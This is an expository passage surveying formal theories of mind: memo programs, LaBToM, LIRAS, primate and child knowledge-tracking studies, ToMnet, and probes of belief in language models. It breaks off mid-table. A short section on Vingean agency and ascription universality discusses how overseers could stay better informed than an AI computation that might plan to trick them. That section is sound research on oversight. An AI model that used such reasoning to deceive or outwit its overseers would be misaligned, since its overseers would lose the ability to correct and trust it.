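Suppose Zoe wants to avoid Ali, who goes to one of two bars after work and prefers a near one. He works at City Hall, which is 1 km from Tony's and 4 km from the other bar, or at the library, which is 4 km from Tony's and 1 km from the other bar. Zoe does not know which, and considers them equally likely. A memo program for her first evening looks like this:

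```
Zoe: thinks[
  Ali: chooses(job in Jobs, wpp=1),
  Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=1/distance(job, bar))
]
Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=Pr[bar != Ali.bar])
```

The line about jobs gives both jobs the same weight because Zoe is unsure about Ali's job, not because Ali picks it at random.

If Ali works at City Hall, Tony's has weight 1 and the other bar has weight 1/4, so he goes to Tony's with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. If he works at the library, he goes there with probability 0.2. Zoe therefore calculates the probability that Ali goes to Tony's as 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. She has no reason to prefer either bar, so she is equally likely to go to each.

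Suppose Zoe goes to Tony's and finds Ali there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he works at City Hall rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) continues its version of the story to a second evening. If Ali chooses afresh, Zoe now expects him at Tony's with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so she goes there with probability 0.32. No single Bayesian network can represent this, because her second choice depends on her inference about Ali.

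### When a language can express too much

A programmer could write all this in WebPPL, or in any general-purpose language. But memo adds restrictions, and the 2025 paper shows why they help. The natural WebPPL program for Zoe draws a bar at random for her, draws one for Ali, and keeps only the runs in which the two bars differ. This follows a standard way to program a purposeful choice, which is to assume the goal was achieved and infer the action that led to it. But the program then returns a zero chance that they meet.

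| Ali goes to | Zoe goes to | Correct probability | WebPPL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony's | Tony's | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tony's | the other bar | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| the other bar | Tony's | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| the other bar | the other bar | 0.25 | 0 |

Each of them still goes to Tony's half the time, so a programmer who checks only Zoe's choice will not notice anything wrong. The mistake is easier to see if Zoe likes Tony's so much that the program draws it for her nine times in ten. In the runs the program keeps, Ali then goes to the other bar nine times in ten, because Zoe's choice is controlling his, although nothing about him has changed. WebPPL does not record whose choice each random variable represents, so discarding the runs in which Zoe's plan fails can change Ali's behaviour as well as hers.

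In the 2026 version, Zoe wants to find Ali but does not know where he is, yet a similar program returns a near-100% chance that they meet. Chandra and colleagues write that even experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake.

In memo, an agent must know the value of any expression that sets the probabilities of its choice. Zoe knows how likely she thinks it is that Ali is at a given bar, so her choice can depend on that probability. She doesn't know which bar he is actually at, so if the programmer makes her choice depend on that, memo reports an error instead of computing a wrong number. A more expressive language allows additional statements, but some of them describe minds that nobody thinks exist.

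The designers can also relax the rule. Without it, memo would allow agents who can read minds, which might suit a model of how young children think of their parents.

### Saying that Zoe knows

Suppose Ali has posted his whereabouts online and Zoe has read the post, but the modeller has not. The modeller writes one statement in which Ali chooses a bar, and adds `Zoe: knows Ali.bar`. These two lines express egocentric ignorance, because the program gives each bar a probability while Zoe knows which one Ali chose. Bob's coin works the same way, with heads and tails equally likely and Bob knowing which came up. However, the programmer has to list the possible answers in advance, so memo gives Ann no way to represent the doubled die.

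A modeller can also learn about the world from what it thinks the target knows. The 2026 paper includes a model of a scene that Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed to infants in 2003, in which an agent jumps on its way to a goal and something hides the space beneath the jump. The observer in the model does not know whether there is a wall there, but thinks that the agent knows. Jumping takes effort, and an agent that knew the way was clear would probably have walked, so seeing the jump makes the observer think a wall is more likely. A separate physics program works out where each jump or walk would end, and memo itself contains nothing about walls. Chandra and colleagues take this to show that a theory of mind can be self-contained and still draw on everything else a person knows.

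The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical smaller language, memo-junior, to represent how a three-year-old might think about minds. It keeps `chooses` and `knows` but drops `thinks` and `observes`. Full memo can express that Ali goes to a near bar while Zoe thinks he goes to a cheap one, but memo-junior can't, because nobody in it can have a belief that differs from the facts. It can describe Sally only as knowing or not knowing where the marble is. If she knows, she will look in the box, which is the wrong answer young children tend to give.

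Yet memo-junior is enough to model Bob and the coin. The whole program represents the modeller's picture of the situation, so expressing the modeller's uncertainty doesn't require `thinks`, and `knows` can express Bob's knowledge. Someone would need `thinks` only if they also wanted to model Ann and her ignorance of the coin. A modeller restricted to memo-junior is therefore a precise version of the creature imagined in the first section, which keeps track of who has seen what but cannot attribute a false belief.

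Chandra and colleagues connect this to the view that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. They note that `knows` takes less code to implement than `thinks` or `observes`. `knows` also appeared 87 times in the 24 models in memo's documentation, against 43 for `thinks` and 39 for `observes`. These facts are weak evidence about minds, since they introduced `knows` partly as a shorthand to save programmers effort.

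### From English sentences to formulas

Most people describe minds in ordinary language, not in code. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a system called LaBToM to model how people judge sentences about what someone believes. A language model translates the sentence into a formula. A Bayesian model like the one for the food trucks then infers the person's beliefs from their behaviour, and uses these to estimate whether the formula is true. The formal language includes these definitions:

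| English | Definition |
|---|---|
| A believes that φ | A gives φ a probability of at least 0.75 |
| A believes that φ might be true | A gives φ a probability of at least 0.20 |
| A knows that φ | A believes that φ, and φ is true |
| A knows if φ | A knows that φ, or A knows that φ is false |
| A knows what colour the key is | there is a colour such that A knows that the key has it |

The last row has the same form as Moore's formula for Mary's number, so an observer can judge that the sentence is probably true without knowing the colour.

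Ying and colleagues tested LaBToM on animations of a player in a maze. The player wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and may have to look for keys in boxes. Neither the player nor the viewer can see into a closed box. Forty-two people watched the animations and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as one saying that the player thinks a red key is most likely in box 1. Ying and colleagues discarded unsuitable sentences, leaving 469. For each of the 20 mazes, they selected five sentences about the player's current beliefs and five about the player's beliefs at the start. Another 94 people rated how likely the sentences about current beliefs were to be true, and 104 rated those about initial beliefs.

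The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with the average human ratings. The second and third rows are ablations, versions of LaBToM with one part removed.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player heads for the gem without planning to fetch keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player already knows where all the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
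| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In the ablations, a model in which the player cannot be mistaken is almost useless for judging sentences about belief, and one in which the player cannot plan fails to infer what the player believed at the start.

Ying and colleagues also translated 125 of the sentences into a more basic notation, which can express exactly the same things but has no words for believing or knowing, only comparisons of probabilities. A small language model, restricted to grammatical formulas, translated 91% of the sentences correctly into the richer notation but only 42% into the basic one. A different small model without that restriction translated 80% correctly into the richer notation and 68% into the basic one. The richer notation was easier to translate into because its structure resembles that of English,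 but how much easier depended on the translator.

The researchers chose the thresholds, such as 0.75 for "believes", to fit the human ratings. This choice had a limited effect, because even the worst-fitting thresholds they found gave a correlation of 0.71. To keep the calculation manageable, LaBToM builds each possible initial belief out of three equal parts, so every starting probability is a multiple of one third. None of these falls between 0.70, the threshold for "likely", and 0.95, the threshold for "certain", so LaBToM can't distinguish a player who at first thinks a key is likely to be in box 3 from one who is certain of it.

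### Writing the model on the spot

LaBToM's designers wrote its model of the maze by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system that uses a language model for this step too. LIRAS gives Gemini 2.0 Flash the written instructions and pictures for a task. Gemini then writes a formal description of the environment and the agent, including what the agent might want, believe or prefer to avoid. A separate inference engine works out which mental states best explain what the agent did.

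They tested LIRAS on the food-truck animations, on an earlier study of an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain, and on five versions of the key puzzle, with 20 new participants for each. The table shows how well LIRAS and two alternatives correlate with human judgements. One alternative is LIRAS without the inference engine, so Gemini answers from the formal description it has written. The other is OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

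| Task | LIRAS | No inference engine | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Keys, ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Keys, two needed per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Keys, reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Keys, open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
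| Keys, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Even with a good description of the situation, Gemini did badly when it had to draw the conclusions itself. On the key puzzles, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half (0.73 to 0.80). Its score for beliefs about food trucks was close to that of the model Baker and colleagues built by hand, but its score for desires was lower.

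LIRAS had considerable help. Its instructions listed the possible actions and gave the grid size, it read each picture one square at a time, and it generated models until one ran without errors. It does not yet handle competition between agents well. The language models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have closed the gaps.

In 2026 Chandra and colleagues connected a language model, DeepSeek v4, to memo. In one of their examples, Travis lives in San Diego and looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, then buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model wrote a program in which Rachel attends one of nine campuses, Travis knows which, and he picks a convenient way to travel. Irvine is close enough to drive to, so the program's answer is that he probably doesn't think she studies there.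 The program calculates where Rachel is likely to be, although the question is about Travis's belief. This works because knowing is factive, so the campus Travis has in mind must be the right one. When the question was whether it is quicker to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the language model wrote ordinary Python without memo. Chandra and colleagues call this a proof of concept and give examples but no success rate.

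### Do minds use such a language?

LaBToM and LIRAS show that a modeller can achieve a lot with a formal language for describing minds. It is much harder to establish that people have such a language in their heads, and the correlations between model predictions and human ratings provide little evidence either way. On four of the five key puzzles, o3 matched human ratings about as well as LIRAS did, without an explicit model of the agent or a separate inference engine. Correlations also cannot be evidence for memo over Python, since every memo program has a Python equivalent that makes the same predictions.

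The 2026 paper claims outright that memo is a model of the typical adult's theory of mind, and supports this with a better kind of argument, based on what memo forbids. Programmers who write the faulty program for Zoe can see that a zero chance of meeting is wrong, so they must understand something about minds that WebPPL leaves out. But by their own account, memo's creators chose its rules to match their own intuitions, so memo's agreement with those intuitions doesn't test the theory. Researchers could test it by checking whether other people also find the situations that memo rejects incoherent.

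Children offer another test. The same statement, `thinks`, covers both false belief and uncertainty, so a child limited to memo-junior should have trouble with Sally and with Zoe, who has to weigh up two places where Ali might be. If children reliably managed one of these long before the other, memo-junior would wrongly describe the earlier stage. However, the 2025 paper notes that a child may seem to use two or three theories of mind on the same day, and compares this to programmers who kept using Python 2 for years after Python 3 came out. If a child can switch between languages from task to task, almost any pattern of success and failure will fit.

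Chandra and colleagues also cite brain imaging, in which certain regions respond strongly to stories about what people think and not to stories about physical representations, while the language regions respond equally to both. This finding supports a specialised system for thinking about minds, but such a system need not have statements or a grammar.

LaBToM did worst on sentences about what the player knew at the start, where its correlation with people's ratings was 0.31 even with hand-checked translations. In one maze, the player walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. LaBToM infers that the player has a strong belief about what is in the third box. Since that belief may well be true, it assigns a probability below 50% to the claim that the player doesn't know what is in the box. People rated this claim as more likely true than false, apparently because the player had not yet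 looked inside. Ying and colleagues had defined knowledge as true belief, but their participants seem to have also wanted a reason for the belief, such as having seen the key.

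## Tracking knowledge instead of belief

LaBToM infers what the player believes and then checks whether that belief is true. Many philosophers also start from belief, analysing knowledge as true belief that meets some further condition. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, argue that people and other primates do not attribute knowledge this way. In their view, a modeller can represent what a target knows without representing any of its beliefs, and this ability is more basic than representing beliefs. If they are right, Ann can understand that Bob knows how the coin landed without first attributing to him a belief whose content she leaves blank. Their claim is about how one mind represents another, so it leaves open whether Bob could know something without believing it.

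### Four marks of knowledge

Phillips and colleagues identify knowledge by four features:

- It is factive. Someone who thinks the moon landing was real can say that Bob believes it was faked, but not that he knows it was.
- It is more than true belief. John thinks he has a house key in his pocket. That key has fallen out, but another one, which he has forgotten about, is in his jacket's other pocket. His belief is true by luck, so it seems wrong to call it knowledge.
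- Others can know things that the modeller does not. One can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where to buy one.
- It is not tied to one sense. People can come to know something by seeing it, hearing it or working it out.

The third feature is egocentric ignorance, in which the target knows something the modeller does not. Altercentric ignorance is the reverse. Researchers can use the four features to test whether an animal or infant attributes knowledge or only notices what others can see.

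### What apes and monkeys track

In 2009, Krachun and colleagues put chimpanzees and bonobos in Ann's position. A human competitor watched someone put food in one of two containers. The ape could see that the competitor had a clear view, but could not see which container held the food. The experimenters then swapped the containers while both watched, and the competitor reached for one. The apes tended to choose the container he reached for. In another version, the experimenters swapped the containers while the competitor was not watching, so he reached for the wrong one. The apes should then have chosen the other container, but they did not, although five-year-old children did.

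Phillips and colleagues take the first result as evidence that apes can represent egocentric ignorance. They add that the apes were not blindly following the competitor's reach, because they ignored it if they had been shown that the food was in the other container. But apes would also produce all three results if they followed a simpler rule of choosing what the competitor reaches for unless they know the food is elsewhere. Testing apes with a competitor who had never seen where the food went would help to separate the two explanations, because an ape that tracks knowledge would have no reason to follow his reach.

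Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested whether chimpanzees distinguish knowledge from true belief. Nagel (2017) describes the experiment in detail in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*. Two chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a good piece of food in one of three containers. A fourth container held a poorer piece. One chimpanzee, the competitor, chose first, and the other then chose without seeing what the competitor had taken. If the competitor knew where the good piece was, it had probably taken that piece, and the second chimpanzee was better off choosing the poorer one.

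Before either of them chose, the experimenter lifted the good food out and either put it back or moved it to another container. Sometimes the competitor saw this, and sometimes a screen blocked its view. The second chimpanzee went for the good food more often if the competitor had not seen, but it made no difference whether the food had been moved or put back. If the food had been put back, the competitor still had a true belief about where it was and would probably take it. Six-year-old children allowed for this, and were less likely to go for the good food when it had been put back than when it had been moved.

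Phillips and colleagues describe a similar result for rhesus monkeys in *Actual Knowledge*, their reply to commentators. A person saw a piece of fruit go into one of two containers. Then, while a screen blocked the person's view, either the container moved off the fruit and back, or the fruit moved out of the container and back. Monkeys look longer at things they do not expect, so the researchers measured how long they looked at what the person did next. If only the container had moved, the monkeys expected the person to reach for the fruit where it was. If the fruit had moved, they had no expectation about where the person would reach. The person had the same true belief in both conditions, so a monkey that tracked true beliefs should have responded the same way in both.

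It is less clear whether other primates can represent false beliefs. Three sets of studies published between 2016 and 2019 suggest that great apes can, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no such evidence for monkeys.

### Children and adults

Children also seem to attribute knowledge before belief. Many three-year-olds can tell whether someone knows what is in a closed box from whether that person has looked inside, but children usually cannot attribute a false belief until they are four or older. Evidence of egocentric ignorance appears even earlier. In one study, infants saw that an adult had hidden an object in one of two boxes, but could not tell which. When the adult pointed to one of the boxes, the infants searched it. In another study, twelve-month-olds pointed more when an adult was likely to tell them something new than when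 the adult was likely to tell them something they already knew.

Beliefs that are true by luck are hard for children too. In one story, Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, eats some, and considers putting it in the green cupboard, but puts it back in the red one. Four- to six-year-olds often fail to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard, although children of this age can attribute knowledge.

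In a 2018 study, adults read about someone who had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about something. They then judged as quickly as they could whether the person "knows" or "thinks" that it was so. They were faster both to attribute and to deny knowledge than belief. French speakers showed the same pattern with *sait* and *pense*. If people attributed knowledge by first attributing a belief and then checking it, judgements about belief should have been faster. Part of the difference may come from the word "thinks", which can suggest that the speaker has doubts, but this would not obviously explain why people were also slower to deny beliefs.

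People sometimes say that someone knows a fact but not that she believes it. In another study, participants read about Kate, who has often studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but is not confident that she remembers it. In the exam, she decides to guess and correctly writes 1603. Most participants agreed that she knew the date, but only a small minority agreed that she believed it.

### Representing a fact one does not have

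On a simple account, people attribute knowledge by marking facts in their own picture of the world as known to someone else. Ann knows there is a coin under Bob's hand, so she can mark that fact as known to Bob. But she doesn't know how the coin landed, so she has no fact to mark.

In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby (2021) propose a solution based on an analogy with maps. A modeller's own map is the set of propositions it takes to be true, and it keeps another map for the target. They argue that to have a theory of mind, a modeller must track how the target's understanding of the situation changes and keep that understanding separate from its own, but need not be able to represent anything it takes to be false.

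If the target knows less than the modeller, the modeller can copy its own map and remove whatever the target has missed, but if the target knows more, the modeller doesn't know what to add. Phillips and Norby conclude that the modeller then needs a set of maps, one for each thing the target might know, which they call a "map of maps". In the coin example, Ann's two maps match the two worlds she considers possible. Neither contradicts her own map, because she has no view on how the coin landed. To represent Sally's false belief, a child needs a map that does contradict the child's own, with the marble where the child knows it isn't.

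Phillips and Norby compare this to the difference between asking what happens if it rains tomorrow and asking what would have happened if it had rained yesterday, when it didn't. Only the second question requires imagining something one believes is false. Young children who fail simple tests of the second kind of reasoning also fail the false-belief task, but they pass very similar tests of the first kind. This suggests that the false-belief task is hard partly because of a general difficulty with imagining what is false, rather than a difficulty with understanding minds.

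A map of maps can become very large. Ann would need up to ten thousand maps to represent Pat as knowing a four-digit number, but with McCarthy's concepts she could do it in one formula. Phillips and Norby expect people to simplify by considering only the likely candidates.

Several commentators on *Knowledge before Belief*, including Tomasello and Westra, proposed instead that to attribute knowledge is to relate someone's mind to the actual world as the modeller understands it. In *Actual Knowledge*, Phillips and colleagues agree and say this explains why knowledge is factive, since modellers cannot relate someone to a part of the world they think does not exist. For instance, people who do not think souls have a weight cannot regard anyone as knowing what a soul weighs.

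However, Phillips and colleagues reject the idea that the modeller only marks the objects in its own picture of the world that the target has come across. Apes can treat another ape as knowing whether there is fruit in a box even when they don't know themselves. An ape that doesn't know has no fruit in its own picture to mark. Phillips and colleagues say that it represents the other ape as understanding that part of the world, however it actually is. Similarly, someone who cannot play the zither can think that there are ways of playing it and that other people know them.

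Their reply does not specify what form this representation takes. The modeller may mark a question as one the other agent can answer, instead of marking a particular fact as known. An ape that knows there is food in one of two containers, but not which one, can represent the food as having a location and mark that location as known to the competitor. The `knows` statement in memo works this way, which avoids building a separate map for each possible answer.

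### Factive and non-factive states

Nagel finds support for a similar view in language. We can say that Carla knows where the ball is, but not that she thinks where the ball is. Verbs for knowing and verbs for thinking differ in this way across languages. Clauses such as "where the ball is" let speakers describe what better-informed people know without giving the answer.

Some developmental psychologists divide the states that children attribute into accurate and inaccurate information. Nagel objects that this leaves out two common cases, since a modeller may attribute a belief without knowing whether it is true, or attribute knowledge of the answer to a question without knowing the answer. She instead distinguishes factive states, such as knowledge, from non-factive ones, such as belief, which remains non-factive even when it is true. On her account, even a true belief is harder to represent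 than knowledge, which fits the chimpanzees' failure to predict a competitor whose belief was true by luck.

She also argues that in standard false-belief tasks, the content of the belief is always something the target used to know. Sally knew that the marble was in the basket. She no longer knows this once someone moves it, but a child who remembers what she knew can attribute it to her as a belief. Tracking knowledge may therefore be a step towards attributing belief as well as an alternative to it.

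### When tracking knowledge is worth it

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, built a formal model to find out when a modeller is better off tracking knowledge instead of belief. An item goes into one of several boxes, chosen at random, and an actor may or may not see which. The item may then move, without the actor noticing, to a randomly chosen box, which can be the same one. Apart from occasional mistakes, the actor looks in the box where it last saw the item, or picks a box at random if it saw nothing. An observer who has seen everything predicts where the actor will look.

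The observer does this by forming a simplified representation, Z, of the relevant facts, X. These are whether the actor saw the item hidden, whether there was a later move, and which box the item went into first. Quillien and Taylor-Davies measure mental effort by the mutual information between X and Z:

I(X; Z) = Σ Pr(x, z) × log [Pr(x, z) / (Pr(x) × Pr(z))]

The effort is the amount that Z reveals about X. It is zero if Z is the same whatever happens, and it increases as Z preserves more detail. Each observer has a capacity that this effort cannot exceed. Quillien and Taylor-Davies calculate which representation within that limit best predicts the actor's choice, given that the observer already knows where the item is now. They don't count this knowledge toward the effort because the observer would want it anyway, for example to get the food.

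The main example has three boxes. The actor sees the item hidden with probability 0.2, and the item later moves with probability 0.05. A representation that perfectly records whether the actor knows where the item is takes about 0.70 bits. One that perfectly records which box the actor believes holds the item, if any, takes about 1.04 bits. With ten boxes, the first would still take 0.70 bits, but the second would take 1.39. The smaller representation loses useful information only if the actor saw the item hidden and it then moved, which happens in 1% of cases.

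With these settings, the best policy for an observer with low capacity is to track what the actor knows and ignore which box the actor believes the item is in. In general, this policy does best when unseen moves are rare, the actor sees the item being hidden in a low to moderate share of cases, and there are many boxes. Tracking beliefs is better when false beliefs are common or the observer has spare capacity. The advantage of tracking knowledge disappears if the observer has to use capacity to represent where the item is now.

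Quillien and Taylor-Davies then tested observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| What the actor has | Prediction at capacity 0 | Prediction at capacity 0.5 | Prediction at capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | leans towards the item's box | the item's box | the item's box, more strongly |
| A false belief | leans towards the item's box | almost no preference | the box where the actor last saw it |
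| No information | leans towards the item's box | almost no preference | almost no preference |
| A belief that is true by luck | leans towards the item's box | almost no preference | the item's box |

The middle observer makes some of the same mistakes as other primates. It makes no clear prediction about an actor with a false belief, and primates in one such test found every outcome equally surprising, even a reach towards a box that had never held the item. It also fails when a belief is true by luck, and does worse there than the observer with no capacity at all. Young children make this mistake too, but on the false-belief task they typically expect Sally to look where the marble really is, whereas the middle observer only slightly favours that location. Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that their model does not account for this.

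If false beliefs are rare, even high-capacity observers mostly track knowledge, and represent the content of a belief only when the belief is false, or is true by luck. This could help explain why adults judge knowledge faster than belief.

The model explains less about Ann. Its observer saves effort by reusing its own knowledge of where the item is, so the main experiments cover altercentric ignorance, but Ann has no such knowledge to reuse. She can easily remember that Bob looked at the coin, but she cannot predict his answer from that. Remembering that he looked is more useful for learning from him, which Phillips and colleagues think is the main purpose of attributing knowledge. Quillien and Taylor-Davies report further simulations in which observers could use the same representations to work out the state of the world from someone else's behaviour.

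### Where tracking knowledge fails

A modeller that tracks only knowledge has the same limitation as one restricted to memo-junior. If Bob misreads the coin and Ann learns how it landed, she can record that he does not know, but not that he will bet on the wrong side. She therefore cannot exploit his mistake or plan to deceive him.

Ann also has difficulty if she doesn't know whether Bob is right. Suppose Bob and Carol both look at the coin, and Bob says it landed heads but Carol says tails. At most one of them knows, and Ann may not know which. She can consider the case where Bob knows and the case where Carol does, but in each she can say only that the other is ignorant. To explain why both are willing to bet, she has to attribute to each an opinion that may be false.

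### Targets that know far more

False beliefs matter less if the target knows far more than the modeller about everything relevant. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. In formal work on agents that design other agents, the corresponding rule is that the designer may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The designer can reason about whatever action the successor chooses, much as Ann reasons about whatever number Pat knows.

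AI safety researchers use the term Vingean agency, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for cases in which a modeller can predict the outcome from the target's goals but cannot predict the actions that will lead to it. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Whether something is an agent in this sense depends on who is modelling it, because someone who could calculate every move would not need to mention goals. Some see this as a problem for the idea, while others reply that the same is true of any useful abstraction. For example, the densities of helium and air can be used to predict that a helium balloon will rise, and this remains a good explanation even though someone with enough computing power could follow every molecule instead.

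If the modeller thinks that the target is never mistaken, it may not need a separate model of the target's beliefs. It will believe anything it knows the target believes, and its own beliefs are its best guide on everything else. One objection is the case of a mediocre physicist modelling the inventor of general relativity. He knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he does not understand what this means. To predict physical events, he should keep using Newton's physics, even where it conflicts with her beliefs. So it seems he should keep a list of her known beliefs to predict what she does, and use his own picture of the world for everything else.

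One reply is that because the physicist trusts the inventor, he also believes that time and space are relative, even if he can do little with the idea. He can then treat Newton's physics as an approximation, so he doesn't need two conflicting sets of beliefs. Similarly, a customer can share a mechanic's belief that repairs often need a wrench without knowing which bolt the mechanic will turn. The reply works less well if the inventor starts writing mathematics that the physicist can't even divide into equations, because he then has no sentence to believe and can only learn patterns in what she writes.

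This approach also requires the modeller to be right about the target's goals. A beginner who mistakenly thinks the grandmaster is trying to lose will predict the wrong result. People who oversee a powerful AI system may not want to rely on an assumption about its goals. A much stricter proposed standard, ascription universality, requires an overseer to be better informed than any computation it oversees, under any reasonable account of what that computation believes. Ann would fail this standard even in the coin example, because Bob knows how the coin landed and she does not.

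The proposal defines "better informed" from the point of view of a judge. Suppose the overseer gives a plan a 30% chance of causing harm, while the beliefs ascribed to the computation imply 5%. For the overseer to count as better informed, a judge who learned both figures should also estimate about 30%. The judge must defer to the overseer in this way on every other quantity too, whatever else the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs, within some technical limits. The judge should then expect that any plan by the computation to trick the overseer would fail, because the computation has no useful information that the overseer lacks.

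The overseer cannot meet this standard just by asking the computation what it believes. Suppose the computation searches for a program that labels pictures well, then applies that program to a new picture. One could say that the computation believes the picture contains a curve typical of dogs, although it never states this. If such clues have proved reliable, the overseer must account for everything they imply. The overseer may use more computing power than the computation, but ideally only slightly more.

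The definition is provisional and does not settle which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. Critics argue that one cannot infer a computation's beliefs from its outputs without first making assumptions about how it makes mistakes. Without such assumptions, one could interpret a losing chess move as a mistake by a program whose goal is to win, or as a good move by one whose goal is to lose.

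## Predictors that learn, and what language models represent

In each approach so far, somebody decides in advance what a mind contains. Halpern and Rêgo chose operators for knowledge and awareness, Baker and colleagues assumed that people plan from beliefs and desires, and memo has a built-in statement for thinking. One could instead train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict what agents will do without specifying any of this. If good predictions depend on what each agent has seen, training should lead the network to represent that information in whatever form works, so nobody would need to write a language of belief.

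Researchers can easily check how well such a network predicts. Finding out what it represents is harder, because they have to look inside it.

### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced a network of this kind called ToMnet. It watches an agent it has never met in a few episodes of a simple game, then predicts what the agent will do in a new one. The game takes place on a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and four coloured objects, and each agent has its own preferences among the objects. ToMnet consists of three networks, which learn together:

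- The character net takes in the agent's past episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers.
- The mental state net takes in what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the first list, and produces a second list.
- The prediction net takes both lists and the current state of the grid, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it will end up consuming and the squares it will visit.

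The names describe what Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped each network would do. The training did not require the lists to stand for preferences or beliefs.

In one experiment the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, so Rabinowitz and colleagues could calculate the best possible predictions by Bayes' rule. ToMnet's predictions came close to these. Its weights acted as a prior over the agents it might meet, and the character net's list recorded what it had learned about the current one. This resembled spreading probability over types, but nobody had to list the types. In a later experiment, after the researchers limited how much information the list could hold, ToMnet sorted one group of agents into two subgroups that the researchers had not known about. Some agents explored by following the wall on their right, and others followed the wall on their left. Someone listing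 types by hand would probably have left these subgroups out.

For the false-belief test, each agent could see only the five-by-five window of squares around itself. It had to reach a subgoal before consuming its preferred object, and when it stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the objects would instantly swap places. The agent changed course if the swap happened inside its window, but otherwise its next move was the same as if nothing had changed. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swaps that the agent missed, so it was in the position of the child who watches someone move Sally's marble.

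ToMnet correctly predicted that agents it had not trained on would react to swaps they could see and largely carry on after swaps they couldn't. But it did not learn a sharp boundary between the two, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent. The results were much the same when ToMnet was trained without swaps, so it could not have memorised how agents respond to them. It might still have relied on something simpler than a concept of false belief, such as the rule that agents head for wherever an object was when it was last in their window. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that the ability can arise just from observing competent agents act on partial information, and did not credit any special feature of ToMnet's design.

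Predictions of behaviour reveal only beliefs that soon affect behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. ToMnet learned that agents with narrower fields of view were more likely to report false beliefs. However, Rabinowitz and colleagues did not expect the method to scale in that form, because it needs the agents' own reports as training data and no observer could learn to predict an agent's beliefs about every possible subject.

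ToMnet had to infer each agent's preferences and field of view, but it always had at least as much information about the grid as the agent did. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it as a future challenge to work out "what someone else knows that we do not".

### Reading a belief from activations

Language models are also predictors. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, much of which describes people who disagree or are mistaken. A language model may learn to track those people's beliefs if doing so helps it predict the text.

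A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read some fact from these activations:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, and w · x is their weighted sum. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers fit w and b to examples with known answers. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations contain the fact in a form that is easy to read.

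In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They added a statement to each story, either that the pitcher contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk. They then trained one probe to predict whether Noor believes the statement, and another to predict whether it is true.

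In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, probes of many attention heads could accurately identify what was true. Probes of most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those of a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. For some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of what was true and what Noor believed. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this kind of probe to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes in video, and found similar heads.

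A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The story states whether Noor saw the swap, so the activations are bound to contain some trace of this, whether or not it affects the answer. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes too. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of the most informative heads in particular directions while the model answered questions about what people like Noor believe. The table shows the proportion of questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly.

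| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
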